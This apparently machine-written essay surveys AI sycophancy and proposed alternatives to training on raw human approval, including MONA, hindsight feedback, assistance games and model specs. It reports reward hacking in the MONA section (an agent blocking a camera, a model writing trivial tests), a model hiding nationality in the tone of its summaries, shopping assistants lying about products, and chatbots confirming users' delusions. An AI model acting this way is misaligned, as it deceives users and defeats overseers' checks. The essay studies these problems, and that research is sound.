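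We also can't infer how often such harm occurs from the number of lawsuits. Most people who suffer harm never sue, and some who sue may be mistaken about the cause, so dividing 33 cases by the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT would give a tiny but unreliable rate. People also turn to chatbots because they are already in crisis. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations.

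Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a given year without it. Many of those 10,000 deaths would follow recent conversations with the assistant even if it had no effect. If it prevents 500 of these deaths and causes 200 others, the total falls to 9,700. The families of the 200 may have a good case, but the prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. The court records could look much the same if the assistant caused 500 deaths and prevented 200. Estimating the real effect would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use the assistant, or who used different versions of it.

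The Claude study found long conversations in which an assistant repeatedly confirmed that the user was under surveillance or had a divine mission. Lawyers didn't select the sample, so the study shows that this behavior occurs outside the lawsuits, which makes that part of the plaintiffs' account more credible. The study also gives a rough rate of the behavior for one assistant. It doesn't give a rate of psychosis or suicide, because the researchers saw single conversations and not what happened to the users afterwards.

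### Measuring sycophancy across assistants

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by promising to include sycophancy tests in its release process. After the court coordinated the lawsuits, OpenAI also announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These are useful because a reply that seems harmless by itself may do damage when it follows many others confirming the same delusion.

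Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, without disappearing. This is compatible with the rise in disempowerment potential among rated Claude conversations, which is a different measure. A newer model could be less sycophantic in response to any given message while more people send it messages that invite sycophancy. Disempowerment potential also includes writing someone's breakup text for them, which needn't involve flattery.

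Anthropic's usage data show how much a rate depends on the sample. The mildest level of belief distortion covers ordinary sycophancy and failures to correct small errors. In the random sample from December 2025, 1.7% of conversations received this rating. Under the same grading criteria, the rate had reached about 5% a month earlier among conversations that users had chosen to rate.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between assistants partly because the models behave differently and partly because the assistants attract different users, so a high rate in one company's records needn't mean that its model is worse. They published their prompts and criteria so that others could repeat the analysis. To compare the models themselves, researchers would have to give each one the same conversations, including long ones, and use the same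 grader for all the answers. The AI graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used flagged the same set of answers at substantially different rates, so a gap between two companies' published figures could come entirely from the choice of grader.

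## Tests of proposed replacements for raw approval

Most of the failures so far involve approval that people gave in a hurry, without the facts, or after a system had influenced them. A defender of approval can accept this evidence and conclude that developers collected the wrong kind of approval. The woman who gives a thumbs-up when the assistant takes her side might judge its answer differently after a night's sleep and a call from her niece. If developers could train on that later judgment, they would still be deferring to her rather than to their own idea of a good life.

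Some proposals adjust the existing signal, for example by penalizing agreement with false claims, rebalancing preference data or ranking posts by survey answers. Others change the point at which people give their approval, or how a system uses it.

### Considered approval

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur therefore uses a method only if Hugh would probably endorse the method itself, whereas a machine that maximizes happiness will use any method that works, even one that would horrify its makers.

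Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage in such a system. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against its makers. But Hugh's judgment limits Arthur's. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Developers could raise that limit by giving Hugh more time, help from AI assistants or the benefit of hindsight.

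Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour.

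Deciding whose reflection counts, and under what conditions, is harder. If the woman thinks about the quarrel alone for three hours, she might cool down and prefer the challenging answer. If she spends those hours with a friend who has always disliked her brother, she might end up angrier. An assistant that supplies the facts can steer her conclusion by choosing which ones to mention. Longer reflection isn't always better. Christiano worried that very long reflection could change a person's priorities, perhaps by convincing them that they live in a simulation, and he preferred something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. That limit is sensible in practice, but the woman could still reach the wrong conclusion, and her brother would still have no say.

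Hugh may also give a high rating to an action he has misunderstood, and an agent that searches for high ratings could find that action. Christiano hoped to prevent this by having Hugh's approval guide the agent's internal reasoning too, so that it would not search for his mistakes. Whether anyone can build such an agent is a separate question. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* treats the idea separately from iterated distillation and amplification, the family of training methods Christiano proposed for building such an agent.

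### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors an action if it leads to high reward now or later. MONA counts only two things:

score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

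The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. A system trained this way can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. This addresses a weakness of short horizons, because an overseer who expects clickbait to leave people disillusioned can mark it down immediately.

One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner and two boxes. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

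Suppose the intended solution takes 6 moves and the cheat takes 15. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the cheat earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that maximizes total reward will cheat.

Under MONA, the approval for a move is the value of the position it leads to, assuming the agent then finishes the task as intended. From the starting position, the right move carries a 0.01 penalty and leaves 5 moves to go, a position worth 0.95, so it scores 0.94. A move toward the camera carries the same penalty but leaves 7 moves to go, a position worth 0.93, so it scores 0.92. The agent therefore makes the right move. The overseer's forecast assigns no value to the second box, so the box doesn't affect the scores.

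Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the data Farquhar's team released, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating, so the method did more than keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

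They found the same pattern with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of tests the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, so this experiment is less like ordinary development.

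MONA can perform worse than ordinary training when ordinary training would have found a good strategy that no overseer foresaw. The researchers cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during a 2016 match and later proved brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would probably have given it a low score. They propose MONA for systems whose plans people can't follow and don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes they think developers can still detect and fix.

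The overseer in Camera Dropbox also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers calculated its forecasts from a perfect solution. Adding noise to the forecasts made the agent less reliable, although it could still do well if it looked a few steps ahead. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with ones learned from examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so this result doesn't establish that learned approval is safe.

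MONA also does not prevent ordinary flattery, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Telling the woman that she was right takes a single step, and if the overseer likes the answer, MONA rewards it just as RLHF would. The method removes the incentive to set up later approval, but the system can still gain by misleading whoever scores its current answer.

### Approval after the outcome

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make the guess too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes showing people the consequences before asking for a rating. The method simulates these consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes dangerous.

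Researchers trained shopping assistants on feedback from a language model that played the customers. Each simulated customer talked to an assistant and then chose a product or bought nothing. In the standard version, the customer then compared the service with that of another assistant. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the purchase met their needs before making the comparison. When a customer wanted an 8K television and none of the products had an 8K screen, an assistant with standard training said that two of them did, while the assistant trained with hindsight answered truthfully.

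The researchers then tested two assistants on 200 people, with half using each one. Participants needed a product that met a requirement and could learn about the products' hidden features only by asking the assistant. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The utility score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when $600 would have been enough scored 0.75.

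| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence for the defender of approval. The first ratings showed no real difference between the assistants, but customers judged them very differently once they learned one more fact. A developer could therefore find out which assistant was better without overruling the customers.

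Shopping is a favorable case, though, because the researchers assigned each person a requirement that a product either met or didn't. No equivalent fact would settle whether the woman should have apologized to her brother. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase had no more reason to lower their rating than the simulated travelers in Williams and colleagues' study.

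The training had little effect on sycophancy in general. On one benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the hindsight version scored 0.667.

Hindsight fails in a more basic way if the system has changed the person who looks back. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries brings more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. Alice eventually eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. She will give a high rating even if a developer first shows her everything that happened. She would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request, but the rating reflects only her later view.

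Liang and colleagues partly address this problem by withholding the assistant's statements from the model that simulates the outcome, so the assistant can't distort that outcome with false promises. This protects the facts the evaluator receives, but the assistant could still influence the standards the evaluator uses to judge them.

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for another reason. If approval depends on outcomes, a system can again gain by arranging those outcomes over several steps. They saw this in a task where a model was supposed to leave the applicant's nationality out of its summaries of loan applications. When its approval depended on the decision another model made using the summary, it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

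The disagreement is partly about which danger is greater. A persuasive answer can distort forecasts, and a system that can shape events or people in the meantime can distort ratings made after the fact. Persuasion seems much more serious for a shopping assistant that has one conversation with each customer. Later ratings offer less protection with a companion that someone talks to every day for a year.

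### Treating approval as evidence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, proposes replacing the pursuit of approval with an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the objective of satisfying the person's preferences. The machine doesn't know these preferences and has to infer them from what the person says and does. It treats a thumbs-up as evidence of what the person prefers, so it gains nothing by flattering them into giving one, because that would make the evidence less reliable.

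Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the machine assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, going ahead without asking is worth 2. If the person can tell good plans from bad ones, asking first is worth 6, because the person will block the bad ones.

The argument depends on how often people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 30% of the time, asking is worth only 3. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as going ahead. Above 40%, a machine designed to help would do better to ignore the person, so a machine that overestimates human error may override sound objections.

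Underestimating error is just as bad. Suppose the assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to want vindication or a good relationship with her brother. It affirms her, and she gives a thumbs-up. People who want vindication give one 80% of the time, and people who want to make peace give one 60% of the time, because affirmation feels good to them too. The thumbs-up should raise the probability that she wants vindication from 50% to 57%. But if the assistant assumes that people who want to make peace give a thumbs-up only 10% of the time, it will raise the probability to 89%. After three thumbs-ups, which it treats as independent, it will be more than 99% sure that she wants vindication, when the right figure is about 70%.

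If an assistant's assumption about what votes mean is fixed, more votes won't show that it is wrong. A person who wants flattery and a person who wants good advice but can't resist flattery may vote the same way. To tell them apart, the assistant needs other evidence, such as what they say they want when they are calm, and a reason to trust that evidence over the votes. Lang and colleagues tested a related idea in simulations, with encouraging results, but they had supplied the correct model of what the evaluator could see.

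Assistance games also don't settle which preferences count when a person's preferences change. An assistant could be right about what a user wants this year and still have caused her to want it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and all of them have this problem.

### Rewarding resistance to pressure and use of evidence

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) address a narrower problem. A single reward for agreeing or disagreeing can't distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from a user from one that responds to a good argument, and punishing every change of mind would produce a stubborn model. They therefore use separate rewards for resisting pressure and for following evidence.

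For each question, the researchers wrote two sets of evidence that supported opposite answers. On whether governments should introduce a universal basic income, one set described a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working, and the other cited estimates of its cost and of how much less people would work. The user, presented as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate, then pressed for a yes. A good model should change its answer when the evidence changes, but not when only the user's credentials do.

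The reward has five parts. It favors answers that stay close to what the model says without pressure, that follow from the evidence provided, and that switch sides when the evidence supports the other side. It penalizes hedging and agreement with the opinion the user is pushing. For mathematics and physics, it adds a term for factual correctness.

The most useful results come from Anthropic's 2023 sycophancy tests, which the researchers had not used in training. When a user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models (from 71.5% to 55% in Llama 3.1) but stayed above 50% in each. The rate at which models gave in to "Are you sure?" fell by at most 4 points. On the ELEPHANT benchmark for personal advice, models validated users less and avoided direct guidance less often, but they got no better at questioning how a user had framed a problem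 or at moral judgments. Emotional pressure on matters of opinion swayed the models about as much as before.

The paper's own measures are harder to interpret. It presents a rise in "context faithfulness" as an improvement, but according to an appendix, higher scores mean the model is less sensitive to the evidence. In a check with artificial answers, the most sycophantic set scored highest on this measure. The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence that the method helped.

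The failures are consistent with what the method rewards. The woman gives a sincere but one-sided account of a quarrel, without claiming to be a Nobel laureate, and the assistant has no other evidence. A model that has learned to follow the evidence it is given may therefore side with her. The training also uses the model's answer without pressure as its standard, so if that answer already flatters her, rewarding the model for staying close to it will preserve the flattery.

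### Written principles and paternalism

Developers can also write principles for how an assistant should treat people and train it to follow them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it not to flatter users or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that while helping them find other support in their life.

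In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI also told them not to be sycophantic, and in the October 2025 version it discouraged behavior that could feed isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values, which include human agency and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and OpenAI described instructions in its announcement as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Anthropic judges reliance by what a person would endorse on reflection, while OpenAI starts closer to what the person has asked for.

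How well principles like these work depends on training and testing. OpenAI's guidelines already opposed sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it had to withdraw in April 2025.

Replacements for raw approval can also be criticized as paternalistic, on the grounds that a company has substituted its own idea of a good life for the user's. The subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back are a hard case for developers. An adult who wants a warm companion, and still wants one after thinking it over, can reasonably object to an assistant that keeps suggesting she call a friend. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. Publishing the rules lets users argue with them, but the company still decides what the rules are.

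The usual reply is that users would endorse the limits if they reflected on them. Some evidence supports this for limits on deception. Liang's shoppers turned against the assistant that had misled them, and some Claude users regretted sending messages it had drafted. An assistant that declines to confirm a falsehood also leaves people free to do what they like. The evidence is much weaker for limits on attachment, where a user may know all the facts and still disagree with the developer. If the developer then insists that she would agree if she thought harder, nothing she says can disprove that claim.

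A company could test whether people want limits on emotional reliance by randomly giving them an assistant with or without the limits, swapping the versions after a few months and then letting everyone choose. If most people chose the limits, the charge of paternalism would be much weaker. That result would still need careful interpretation, because people get used to what they have, as Kirk and colleagues' participants did with the colder chatbots.
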